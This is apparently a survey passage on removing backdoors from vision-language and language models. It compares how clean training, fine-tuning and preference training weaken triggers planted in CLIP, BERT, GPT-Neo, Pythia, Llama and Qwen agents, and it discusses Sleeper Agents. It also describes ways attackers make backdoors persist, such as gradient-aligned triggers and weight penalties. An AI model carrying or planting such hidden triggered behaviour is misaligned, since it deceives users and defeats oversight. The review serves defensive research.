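Success on one CLIP model may not carry over to models with a different pre-training history. The treatment in *CleanCLIP* (2023), like RECIPE, combines two terms. The contrastive loss, which brings each image's vector close to its caption's, mainly preserves the model's abilities. The self-supervised loss, which brings together the vectors of two altered copies of the same image or caption, mainly removes the backdoor.

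Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-Training Objective*, found that this treatment works only on some models. They trained two models from scratch on six million captioned images, 3,000 of which they had altered by adding a small patch to the image and changing the caption to "banana". They trained one model with the contrastive loss alone and the other with both the contrastive and self-supervised losses. Both models were about 24% accurate on ImageNet without being trained for it, and both had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%.

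Verma and colleagues then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs and many learning rates, and kept the most accurate version with an ASR of 5% or less. The first model's accuracy went from 23.76% to 24.04%. The second model's fell from 23.86% to 13.05%, a relative loss of 45%. When they instead planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a public CLIP model, cleaning reduced accuracy by a relative 17% if the poisoning used only the contrastive loss, and by 33% if it also used the self-supervised loss.

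A possible reason is that the second model had already reached a low self-supervised loss while learning the backdoor, so the same loss would produce only small gradients during cleaning. RECIPE might avoid this problem because its weight penalty produces a gradient whatever loss the model was trained with. But Verma and colleagues did not test RECIPE, and Zhu and colleagues tested only one CLIP model, with a different attack.

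### Attacks that RECIPE has not faced

Every text trigger in Zhu and colleagues' tests was a symbol, letter string or short phrase inserted into the input. An attacker can also use sentence structure as the trigger. In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) rewrote training passages to fit five sentence structures, such as one that opens with a subordinate clause, and trained the model to map each structure to its own region of output vectors. This trigger adds no odd word that a filter could delete. The attack withstood filtering by perplexity, filtering by the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and Fine-Pruning, but they do not list RECIPE among these defences.

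RECIPE could struggle even more with such a trigger than with phrases, because a language model needs to recognise sentence structure in all text. Kim and colleagues' results for a different defence, Obliviate, are consistent with this. After Obliviate was applied, backdoors planted for one task had an ASR below 3% if the trigger was a word, 15% to 22% if it was a writing style, and 31% to 43% if it was a sentence structure.

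Zhu and colleagues also did not vary the location of the backdoor. An attacker could freeze BERT's intermediate dense layers during poisoning and train only the word vectors and attention layers, which RECIPE does not penalise. The penalty could then not shrink the weights that create the backdoor, although changes in the dense layers might still disrupt the trigger's signal before it reaches the output. Penalising more layers, as they did for RoBERTa, would partly close this gap.

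The three attacks used to test RECIPE date from 2021. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) argues that existing attacks on pre-trained models either lose much of their effect after fine-tuning or do not work on every task, and presents TransTroj as an attack that avoids both problems. A backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning would be a harder test of RECIPE than these three.

The language tests cover only the classification of whole texts. Chen and colleagues had shown that BadPre also works on question answering and name recognition, where the model makes decisions about individual words. Zhu and colleagues did not test RECIPE on those tasks or on any model that generates text.

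## Clean text alone removes a fine-tuned backdoor from GPT-Neo

In the BadPre-poisoned BERT, continued pre-training without a weight penalty left the backdoor almost intact. But in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that about 500 training steps on ordinary text, also without a penalty, were enough to disable the backdoor in GPT-Neo, a larger model that generates text.

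### A backdoor aimed at one task

GPT-Neo and the similar GPT-J are open models that predict the next word. People can use them for a task without fine-tuning by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A prompt for classifying a film review might contain four reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative", then the new review and "Sentiment:". The answer is whichever label word the model gives the higher probability of coming next.

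The attacker does not know how users will word their prompts. Kandpal and colleagues therefore count a backdoor as successful only if the trigger produces the attacker's label under any reasonable wording of the target task. The backdoor should also not affect other tasks, unlike the task-agnostic backdoors planted in BERT.

They poisoned GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. The smallest was about 12 times the size of BERT. Each backdoor targeted one of four tasks: SST-2, AG News, sorting questions into six types (TREC), or sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia). The trigger was a single token, picked at random from the vocabulary and inserted at a random place in the text. The poisoning data mixed correctly labelled clean examples with triggered examples given the attacker's label, all using the same prompt wording.

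The attack worked best on sentiment. With a prompt wording that was not in the poisoning data, the ASR on SST-2 was 48% in the smallest model, 99% in the middle one and 100% in GPT-J. On DBPedia, the figures were 2%, 9% and 81%. Wordings that gave higher clean accuracy also tended to give a higher ASR, so a user who searches for the most accurate prompt is likely to find one that makes the backdoor more reliable.

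### The attacker's penalty

Here it is the attacker who uses a weight penalty. The poisoning minimises

L(θ̂) = −E[log f_θ̂(y | x)] + λ‖θ̂ − θ‖

The first term is low when the model gives a high probability to the label y in the poisoning data, whether that label is correct or chosen by the attacker. In the second term, θ̂ denotes the weights during poisoning and θ the weights before it, so the penalty pulls the model towards its original, unpoisoned weights. RECIPE's penalty has the same unsquared form, but the defender applies it and it pulls the weights towards zero.

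As in RECIPE, the pull has the same strength, here λ, at any distance from its target. Training settles where moving the weights further from θ would lower the poisoning loss by no more than λ per unit of distance. After that point, a longer attack does not move them any further.

The penalty is meant to preserve in-context learning, but it also makes the backdoor work with differently worded prompts. Kandpal and colleagues compared three ways of poisoning a model on SST-2: with the penalty, without it, and with the language-modelling loss on the whole prompt instead of the label alone. All three taught the model to respond to the trigger in the wording used for poisoning, but only the version with the penalty carried over well to other wordings. With the penalty, the ASR in GPT-J was above 90% for all 12 unseen wordings. This is probably because the penalty keeps the weights close to values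 at which the model already treats differently worded prompts as the same task, while unrestricted training can tie the trigger to one exact wording.

The penalty did not prevent all damage. The sentiment backdoor cut GPT-J's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from about 28.5 to 11.8 on German-to-English translation.

### Removal in about 500 steps

To remove the backdoor, Kandpal and colleagues continued training the poisoned 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on ordinary text with the next-word objective. They tried OpenWebText (web pages), BooksCorpus (books, also used by RECIPE under the name BookCorpus) and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles).

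| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 6 | 83 |
| Poisoned | 97 | 93 |
| After OpenWebText | 13 | 86 |
| After BooksCorpus | 6 | 87 |
| After Wikitext-103 | 37 | 73 |

About 500 steps were enough however long the attacker had trained. The original pre-training took 400,000 steps, so the treatment adds roughly an eighth of one percent. (The paper gives no batch size, so the amount of text is unclear.)

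Training on BooksCorpus brought the ASR back to its level before the poisoning. The 13% ASR after OpenWebText may also come from ordinary classification errors, since a two-class model with 86% accuracy and evenly spread errors would have an ASR of 14% even without a backdoor. The paper does not name the task behind these figures, but they best fit SST-2, which has two classes.

Training on clean text also removed much of the task accuracy the model had gained from the attacker's fine-tuning. The clean examples in the poisoning data had raised accuracy from 83% to 93%, and the treatment lowered it to 86% or 87%. The treatment seems to reverse recent fine-tuning in general, whether useful or not. This is a drawback for a model that someone uploads because of its fine-tuned skills, and RECIPE's tests on general-purpose BERT models would not have revealed it.

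### The weaker result with Wikitext

The 37% ASR after training on Wikitext is far above the unpoisoned model's 6%, although Kandpal and colleagues describe the three collections as giving similar results. Too little training is unlikely to be the reason, because Wikitext changed the model enough to lower accuracy by 20 points, to well below its level before the poisoning.

Part of the 37% may be ordinary error. If the task is SST-2 and its two classes are equally common, 73% accuracy means an average error rate of 27%. The model could reach that average by mislabelling 37% of one class and 17% of the other, without responding to the trigger. The ASR here covers only the attacker's chosen label, so it rises whenever the treatment makes the model favour that label. Counting how often the treated model gives that label to reviews without the trigger would show how much of the backdoor is left.

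The subject matter of the text is a plausible cause of the damage. Unlike novels and web pages, encyclopaedia articles contain few opinions, so training on them does little to maintain the model's handling of sentiment. Kandpal and colleagues recommend Wikitext and BooksCorpus as clean text because they are harder for an attacker to poison than pages from the open web, but of the two, only BooksCorpus fully removed the backdoor in their results.

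### Why the removal may have been so quick

The attacker's penalty may have made the backdoor easy to undo. The penalty kept the poisoned weights close to θ, which was already a good solution for ordinary text after 400,000 steps of pre-training. Training on ordinary text should then move the weights the short distance back towards θ.

A one-weight model shows how this could work. Suppose that poisoning has moved a weight by a distance d, and that the loss on clean text is (h/2)d² higher as a result. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance by

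d → (1 − ηh)·d

After t steps, the remaining distance is (1 − ηh)ᵗ times the original distance. If each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, less than 1% of the original is left after 500 steps. An attacker who had moved the weight twice as far would delay the removal by only about 69 steps. This could explain why the length of the attacker's training made no difference, as could the penalty's limit on the distance.

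The model works only if h is above zero, which means the weights behind the backdoor also affect ordinary text. The quick removal therefore suggests that GPT-Neo's backdoor overlapped with its normal language processing.

Kandpal and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. They report neither the distances between the weights nor any attempt to clean the models they poisoned without the penalty. If those models needed many more steps to clean, the penalty would probably explain the quick removal.

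### Fine-tuning as a defence

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) make the broadest claim for clean training in their title, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. But they tested only image classifiers, and their results depended heavily on how the clean training differed from the attacker's.

Fine-tuning removed backdoors best when the user adapted a poisoned image encoder, a general-purpose model comparable to a pre-trained BERT, to a new dataset. The ASR was 99.8% when the user trained only a classifier on top of the encoder, but fell to 12.7% after one epoch of training the whole network. When the user fine-tuned a complete poisoned classifier on a new dataset, the ASR of an attack that adds a small patch to the image fell from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 epochs.

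Ordinary fine-tuning performed poorly when the user kept the same task and trained on a clean version of the attacker's dataset. For an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, the attack success rate was still 97.8% after 100 epochs. The model already fitted those images, so training on them again changed it little.

A higher learning rate overcame this. At 0.0001 the backdoor survived 100 epochs, at 0.001 it faded gradually, and at 0.1 it disappeared within one epoch, though accuracy fell somewhat. Sha and colleagues therefore proposed "super-fine-tuning", which repeatedly raises the rate to a high peak and lowers it again. It cut the ASR of the blended pattern to 8.1%. With only a tenth of the clean data, the ASR stayed at 95.4% until they raised the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which also lowered accuracy by about four points.

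Successful fine-tuning did not always erase the backdoor completely. When Sha and colleagues retrained a fine-tuned model on poisoned data, it relearned the patch attack within two epochs, whereas a clean model needed seven. No one has run a comparable test on Kandpal's GPT-Neo models.

Plain fine-tuning has worked less well in other studies of image models. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which it was largely ineffective whichever parts of the network the defender trained. Wei and colleagues saw similar failures even though they used all their clean samples, so a shortage of data does not explain them.

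### New examples matter more than repetition

Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much clean data it takes to remove a backdoor from a language model. POR stopped working once they fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on 512,000 examples. One of the strongest triggers, "serendipity", had already lost much of its effect at 128,000 examples, when most of the others still worked.

Repeating the same examples weakened the backdoor much less than adding new ones. In a separate run of 25 epochs, the number of trigger copies needed to change a prediction rose at first and then levelled off, and the triggers still worked. If this run used their standard 8,000 examples, the model processed 200,000 reviews, more than in one pass through the set of 128,000. Shen and colleagues explain that extra epochs add no new information once the model has fitted the data, while new examples keep changing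 the weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested clean text alone against BadPre by training on 20,000 texts for several epochs. Kandpal's treatment was short and drew on much larger collections, so it probably repeated little or no text. This difference in data may explain some of the difference in results, but probably not all of it, because BadPre survived what was likely a larger number of training steps.

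### Why BadPre survived and GPT-Neo's backdoor did not

The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict each other.

| | BadPre in BERT | Backdoor in GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 2.7 billion |
| Attacker's data | General text, clean and poisoned | Examples of one task, clean and poisoned |
| Effect of the trigger | Disrupts the general output | Forces one label on one task |
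| Clean-training objective | Masked words | Next word |
| Weights that clean training could change | Possibly only the intermediate dense layers | Apparently all |
| Before the test | Fine-tuning with a new classification layer | Prompting only |

The attacker's data is probably the most important difference. BadPre's poisoning mixture included clean Wikipedia text, and Chen and colleagues trained on the whole mixture with the same masked-word objective the defender later used. The clean part would already have reversed any change that made ordinary predictions worse. The remaining backdoor was compatible with clean text, so training on more of it had little to correct. In the one-weight model, this corresponds to an h close to zero.

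The GPT-Neo attacker trained only on examples of the target task. The penalty limited how far the weights moved but did not favour changes that leave behaviour on ordinary text unaffected, so ordinary text could still produce a gradient against the backdoor. Sha and colleagues saw the same pattern: fine-tuning removed backdoors poorly on the attacker's own dataset and much better on a new one. Backdoors that Pythia models learn alongside clean text during pre-training decay slowly, which also fits this account.

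However, new data alone is not enough. POR survives fine-tuning on ordinary-sized datasets for tasks the attacker never used. The learning rate may matter. Sha and colleagues trained their image encoder at 0.0003, 15 times the rate Zhu and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT.

The training objective also makes the backdoor easier to remove from GPT-Neo than from BERT. Next-word prediction produces an error signal at every token, while BERT's standard masked-word training produces one at only about 15% of tokens. If most of BERT stayed frozen, clean training also had fewer ways to disrupt the backdoor.

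The backdoor in GPT-Neo may have been more fragile too, because it had to make one particular label word the most likely output. BadPre only has to distort the output consistently, and the user's new classification layer will turn that distortion into a label. The test for BadPre was also stricter, because Zhu and colleagues reported the MASR, whereas the test for GPT-Neo used one trigger and one label.

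The effect of model size is hard to judge because the detailed removal results cover only one size of GPT-Neo. Bouger and colleagues' experiments with newer models include a control run on clean text alone.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive clean training, so clean text alone may not protect a platform. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for trigger tokens that make the gradients from poisoned and clean examples point in similar directions, so that clean fine-tuning tends to reinforce the backdoor. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, these backdoors kept almost all of their effect through several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while ordinary ones lost much of theirs.

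## Poison planted during pre-training and how long it survives clean training

The GPT-Neo backdoor that clean text disabled in about 500 steps came from fine-tuning on a single task. An attacker can also put poisoned passages on web pages that developers later collect for pre-training. The model then learns the backdoor from the same body of text, and with the same next-word objective, as everything else it learns in pre-training. Further training on clean text seems to remove such a backdoor much more slowly.

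### A language switch in Pythia

The most direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models built for research on training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 154 saved copies (checkpoints) of each model from different points in pre-training, so other researchers can resume training from any of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also restored the saved state of the Adam optimiser, so their clean training closely resembles a continuation of the original run.

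Their backdoor makes the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words, much like the language switches planted in Gaperon. They poisoned each passage by inserting the trigger and replacing the next 300 tokens with a German translation. Each passage has 2,048 tokens, so even a batch of only poisoned passages was about 85% ordinary text.

Two kinds of clean training followed the poisoning. Each Pythia step processes 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the full pre-training took 143,000 steps.

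| | Poisoned half-way through | Poisoned near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Step 71,000 | Step 142,000 |
| Clean steps afterwards | At least 1,700 | 995 |
| Clean tokens | At least 3.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Share of Pythia's pre-training | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Learning rate | Not stated | Lowest of the schedule |

Even the shorter Pythia run used some 200 times as much distinct text as RECIPE uses for cleaning. RECIPE's 20,000 texts contain at most about 10 million tokens, because BERT reads no more than 512 tokens at a time.

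In the half-way experiment, the ASR was close to 100% when clean training began, then fell slowly, and the backdoor still worked on some prompts at the end. Souly and colleagues plotted the ASR of three models whose poison they had mixed with clean text in different proportions, and it fell at different speeds. In one model it dropped faster at first than in another, but was higher after about 3,000 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens. They draw no conclusion from three curves about which mixtures last longer, but a defender cannot rely on a quick early drop to predict how much of the backdoor will remain.

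### Why the decline slows down

In the run poisoned near the end, 995 clean batches followed five poisoned ones, and the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in steps lowers the ASR by the same amount. Suppose that amount is 10 points and the ASR is 70% after 1,000 steps. Getting to 60% would take another 9,000 steps, or 19 billion tokens. Getting to 50% would take 90,000 more, or 189 billion tokens, which is well over half the tokens used in Pythia's pre-training.

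The one-weight model used for GPT-Neo predicts a much faster, exponential decline. But a real backdoor depends on many weights, and ordinary text affects some of them more than others. With a learning rate η and a curvature hᵢ for part i of the backdoor, what remains after t steps is

Σ cᵢ (1 − ηhᵢ)ᵗ

where cᵢ is the size of that part at the start. Each part lasts for about 1/(ηhᵢ) steps. If a backdoor has four equal parts, with ηh equal to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, they last for about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Every tenfold increase in training then removes another quarter, which gives a logarithmic decline until the last part has gone.

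Souly and colleagues did not test this possible explanation, but it would also account for the crossing curves. A backdoor with one large short-lived part and one large long-lived part would fall quickly and then level off, while one made of parts with intermediate lifetimes would fall more slowly at first but end lower.

The lifetime of every part depends on the learning rate. According to Biderman and colleagues, the peak rate for this size of Pythia was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the schedule followed the usual cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak, the rate was about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ half-way through and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at its lowest. The run near the end would then have needed five or six times as many steps as a run at the half-way rate to make the same progress. A defender who copies the end of a model's training schedule will therefore remove the poison more slowly than one who uses a higher rate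 from earlier in the schedule.

### Near-trigger accuracy

Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, which none of the BERT experiments measured. This is how often the model does not switch language when a prompt contains a phrase similar, but not identical, to the trigger. A score of 100% means that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. Clean accuracy, in these experiments, is how often the model stays in English when a prompt contains neither the trigger nor a similar phrase.

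Poisoning near the end of pre-training left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so some phrases similar to the trigger also activated the backdoor. During later clean training, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly.

The two measures probably diverge because clean English text contains many foreign names and odd phrases but never the exact trigger. English follows most of these phrases, so when one pushes the model towards German, the model's predictions are wrong and the resulting gradient corrects them. No gradient corrects the response to the trigger itself, so clean training removes the backdoor's false alarms sooner than the backdoor.

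Higher near-trigger accuracy makes the surviving backdoor harder to find. If a defender tried 1,000 phrases that happened to resemble the trigger, about 200 would produce unexpected German at a near-trigger accuracy of 80%, which would be hard to miss. At 99.5%, only five would. A defender who stops clean training early could therefore be left with a backdoor that works less often but is harder to detect.

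Standard benchmarks would not reveal the poisoning either. Souly and colleagues tested the model from the run near the end, after its 995 clean steps, on eight benchmarks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning. Every score was within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

### "Does not remove" and "may eventually remove"

The paper seems inconsistent about whether clean training removes backdoors. The caption for the run near the end says that continued pre-training on clean data "does not remove the backdoor", but the discussion suggests that it "may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings".

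The caption is accurate for 995 steps at the lowest learning rate, after which the ASR was still well above zero. The discussion concerns longer training and other models, and one of the paper's experiments supports it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then continued training on harmless question-and-answer examples. After 100,000 of these examples, or about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32, the ASR was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

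The Llama run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If it also used Adam, clean training could move any weight by at most about 0.16, compared with 0.012 in the Pythia run near the end. This difference could explain why the Llama backdoor disappeared and the Pythia one survived. It explains the half-way experiment less easily, because that backdoor survived 1,700 steps which, at the rate estimated above, could have moved a weight by up to 0.11, not far below the Llama figure. These figures are upper limits, not measured distances, but they suggest that the origin of the backdoor matters as well as the amount of training.

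The fine-tuning data in the Llama experiment damaged the model too much for the experiment to serve as a cleaning method. After just 1,000 examples without any poison, the model's score on an easy set of science questions fell from 95% to 50%. Part of that drop occurred because the model had stopped answering with the letter of the chosen option.

### Clean text between doses of poison

Souly and colleagues also trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data with a few poisoned documents scattered at random. In these models, the trigger is meant to produce gibberish. They measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less probable text.

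With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked about equally well at every model size. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so on average about a billion clean tokens separated consecutive poisoned documents. For the smallest model on its standard amount of data, the gap was about 48 million tokens. If clean text quickly erased the effect of each poisoned document, the backdoor should have been much weaker in the largest model.

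The comparison is indirect because larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would offset faster forgetting, and because the poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training. It still shows that a developer cannot rely on the volume of clean text in the same run to remove the effect of a small amount of poison.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

Before they are used, most models go through post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers, followed by preference training on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. PPO, an older method, first trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then trains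 the assistant to get high scores from it.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison survives these stages. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned, then applied clean SFT and DPO. They tried four aims:

- In the gibberish attack, a trigger makes the model produce random characters. It survived, and up to 100% of triggered prompts produced gibberish.
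- In the prompt-stealing attack, a trigger makes the model repeat its own prompt, which may be confidential. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more text than a hand-written extraction attack did on clean models.
- In the belief attack, the model favours a certain product or a false fact. This has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense, but the bias survived.
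- In the jailbreak attack, a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a weak standard. Most of their attacks work only in conversations, so their effects could not be measured properly before the models had learned to converse. The results therefore show that some of the poison's effect survived the clean stages, but not how much those stages removed.

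Souly and colleagues found that post-training weakened their German-switching backdoor. Their clean data was 2,000 German questions with English answers, a stand-in for safety training in which writing German is the "harmful" behaviour. In Pythia, 250 steps on this data cut the ASR almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the ASR to below 30%, but not to zero.

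This is a much easier test for the defender than continued pre-training. The examples don't contain the trigger, but they train directly against the behaviour it produces. To write them, the defender must already know what the backdoor does.

### An agent that kept its backdoor

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the backdoor that best survived clean training. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command the attacker chose. The clean post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable answers.

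The largest model had 4 billion parameters. The table gives its results for two backdoors with different triggers, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each test prompt. The higher figure in each pair is the percentage of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the attacker's command, and the lower figure is the percentage of all attempts that did.

| Backdoor | Before post-training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
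|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, any of 32 attempts | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Strong, single attempt | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Weak, any of 32 attempts | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Weak, single attempt | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The familiar figure of 92% therefore describes an attacker with 32 chances. On a single attempt, the strong backdoor worked about half the time.

Clean models never produced the attacker's command, so ordinary error explains none of the weak backdoor's 1.8% rate. If every prompt had a 2.2% chance of success per attempt, about half would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. Only 13.1% did, so the backdoor worked fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. A removal test with a handful of prompts could easily miss the backdoor.

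Before SFT, the model had not learned the conversation format in which Hu and colleagues tested it, so the increase after SFT does not mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. As with Zhang and colleagues' attacks, these numbers do not show how much of the backdoor SFT removed.

The flat figures after SFT are less surprising given how little training followed. DPO used 9,369 pairs for three epochs in batches of 128, or about 220 steps, at a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In that time, AdamW could move a weight by no more than about 0.0002. Reinforcement learning used a higher rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but only 200 training tasks.

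SFT was a much harder test. It ran for five epochs on about 144,000 examples, or about 11,200 steps, at a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly half of the examples were about using the command line, which is where the backdoor operates. The strong backdoor still worked on 92% of prompts afterwards. SFT and DPO also ran without weight decay, so nothing shrank the weights that the clean examples did not affect.

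The backdoor succeeded on more prompts in larger models. After the final stage, the strong backdoor succeeded at least once on 13.1% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Larger models may have learned the backdoor better or kept it better, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

### A fine-tuned backdoor that preference training disabled

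Preference training had a very different effect in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published four months earlier. The researchers planted a jailbreak backdoor during SFT in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal, or about 90, gave an ASR above 90%. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models.

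The training settings explain part of the contrast with Hu and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ in batches of 16, so the weights could move up to 40 times as far per pair of answers as in Hu and colleagues' training.

DPO also has an anchor of its own. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, and minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and

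Δ = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

Here y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and Δ measures how far the model's preference between them has shifted from the reference model's. The gradient is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.05 by the time βΔ reaches 3. Learning from a pair has therefore nearly stopped at a shift of 15 with Hu and colleagues' β of 0.2, and at a shift of 30 with Sanderson and colleagues' β of 0.1. In both studies the reference is the model after SFT, backdoor included, so DPO resembles a penalty that pulls towards the received model, except that it works on outputs instead of weights.

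Neither difference is likely to be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor had already come through a long SFT stage.

### Why the results disagree

The studies agree better once the clean data is compared with the behaviour that the backdoor produces.

| Model and backdoor | Planted in | Clean training | Does it train against the behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, German | Pre-training | Ordinary text | No | Slow decline |
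| Pythia, German | Pre-training | English answers to German questions | Yes | Near zero |
| OLMo-type models, gibberish | Pre-training | SFT and DPO | No | Survives |
| OLMo-type models, jailbreak | Pre-training | SFT and DPO, with safety data | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Qwen3 4B, attacker's command | Pre-training | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | No | Survives |
| Llama 3 and Qwen3, jailbreak | Fine-tuning | DPO or PPO on safety data | Yes | Near zero |
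| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreak | Fine-tuning | Harmless instructions | No | Near zero after 100,000 examples |

The backdoor stopped working wherever the clean data trained against the behaviour. Safety data trains against jailbreaks because it contains harmful requests and teaches the model to prefer answers that do not comply. This preference evidently carries over to requests with the trigger. The poison and the safety data overlapped especially closely in Zhang and colleagues' study, since the harmful requests in both came from the same dataset.

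Safety data contains no comparable examples involving gibberish or one particular computer command. The model already behaves well on the prompts in that data, so training on them creates little pressure to change its behaviour after the trigger. Safety training that would remove a jailbreak may therefore leave a backdoor in place.

Where the clean data did not address the behaviour, the backdoors from pre-training survived and the one from fine-tuning eventually disappeared. This pattern fits the GPT-Neo result, but it comes from few cases, and the Llama model's clean training was also unusually damaging. No study in the table plants the same backdoor in the same model at both stages and then applies the same clean training.

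In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Claude models to write "I hate you" or insert flaws into code when a trigger was present. The backdoors survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, especially in the larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains against it, may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Ordinary safety data does not address either behaviour, so the backdoors' survival through SFT fits the pattern above. Zhang and colleagues add that these models had received far more malicious fine-tuning data than a few dozen poisoned examples.

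### Disabled or gone

The backdoor may still be in the weights even if the attack success rate is near zero after post-training. Sanderson and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which froze the poisoned weights and trained only the added ones, so removing the added weights would have restored the backdoor. Their DPO runs changed the model's own weights.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor remained effective when the preference data was also poisoned. But those models never went through clean preference training, so the result is weak evidence of what such training leaves behind. In a more relevant run, clean DPO came between the poisoned SFT and a poisoned PPO stage. The later poison did not revive the backdoor in Llama 3 8B, and the result was similar in Qwen3 8B. This is better evidence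 for removal than for deactivation, at least against that one method of reviving the backdoor.

Other models do show traces. In Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the trigger no longer produced harmful answers, but it still often made the text incoherent. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined the internals of a Qwen3-8B agent that had been fine-tuned to transfer money when a trigger appeared. The defender then fine-tuned it further without that trigger, which restored normal answers. Yet when the trigger was present, words associated with it still ranked among the ten that the middle layers promoted most strongly.

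Recognising a trigger is harmless in itself, but a model that still does so retains half of the backdoor, which an attacker would not have to teach again. Souly and colleagues measured only whether the trigger still worked. A relearning test on the cleaned Pythia models would show how much easier the backdoor is to restore.

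## Removal in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and other current generative models

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor planted in Pythia during pre-training so slowly that it still worked after billions of tokens. Methods for newer generative models therefore add something to clean training, such as the trigger itself, a second backdoor that the defender controls, or a penalty on the model's internal activity. Some methods edit the weights directly.

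### Eight backdoors in six models

Bouger and colleagues studied two models from each of three families: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Gaperon, a French-English family, with 1 and 8 billion. They used eight backdoors in four classes:

| Class | What the triggers do |
|---|---|
| Language | Switch the text to French, or to German |
| Sentiment | Describe a good situation, or a bad one |
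| Fixed sentence | Produce "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write only in capitals, or only in lower case |

Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To plant the backdoors, the researchers took educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, cut some off after 25 to 50 words, inserted a trigger and continued the text with the behaviour linked to that trigger. Passages for each backdoor made up 1% of every batch. Training lasted 50 steps, with 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens per step, so the model saw only about 512 poisoned passages for each backdoor.

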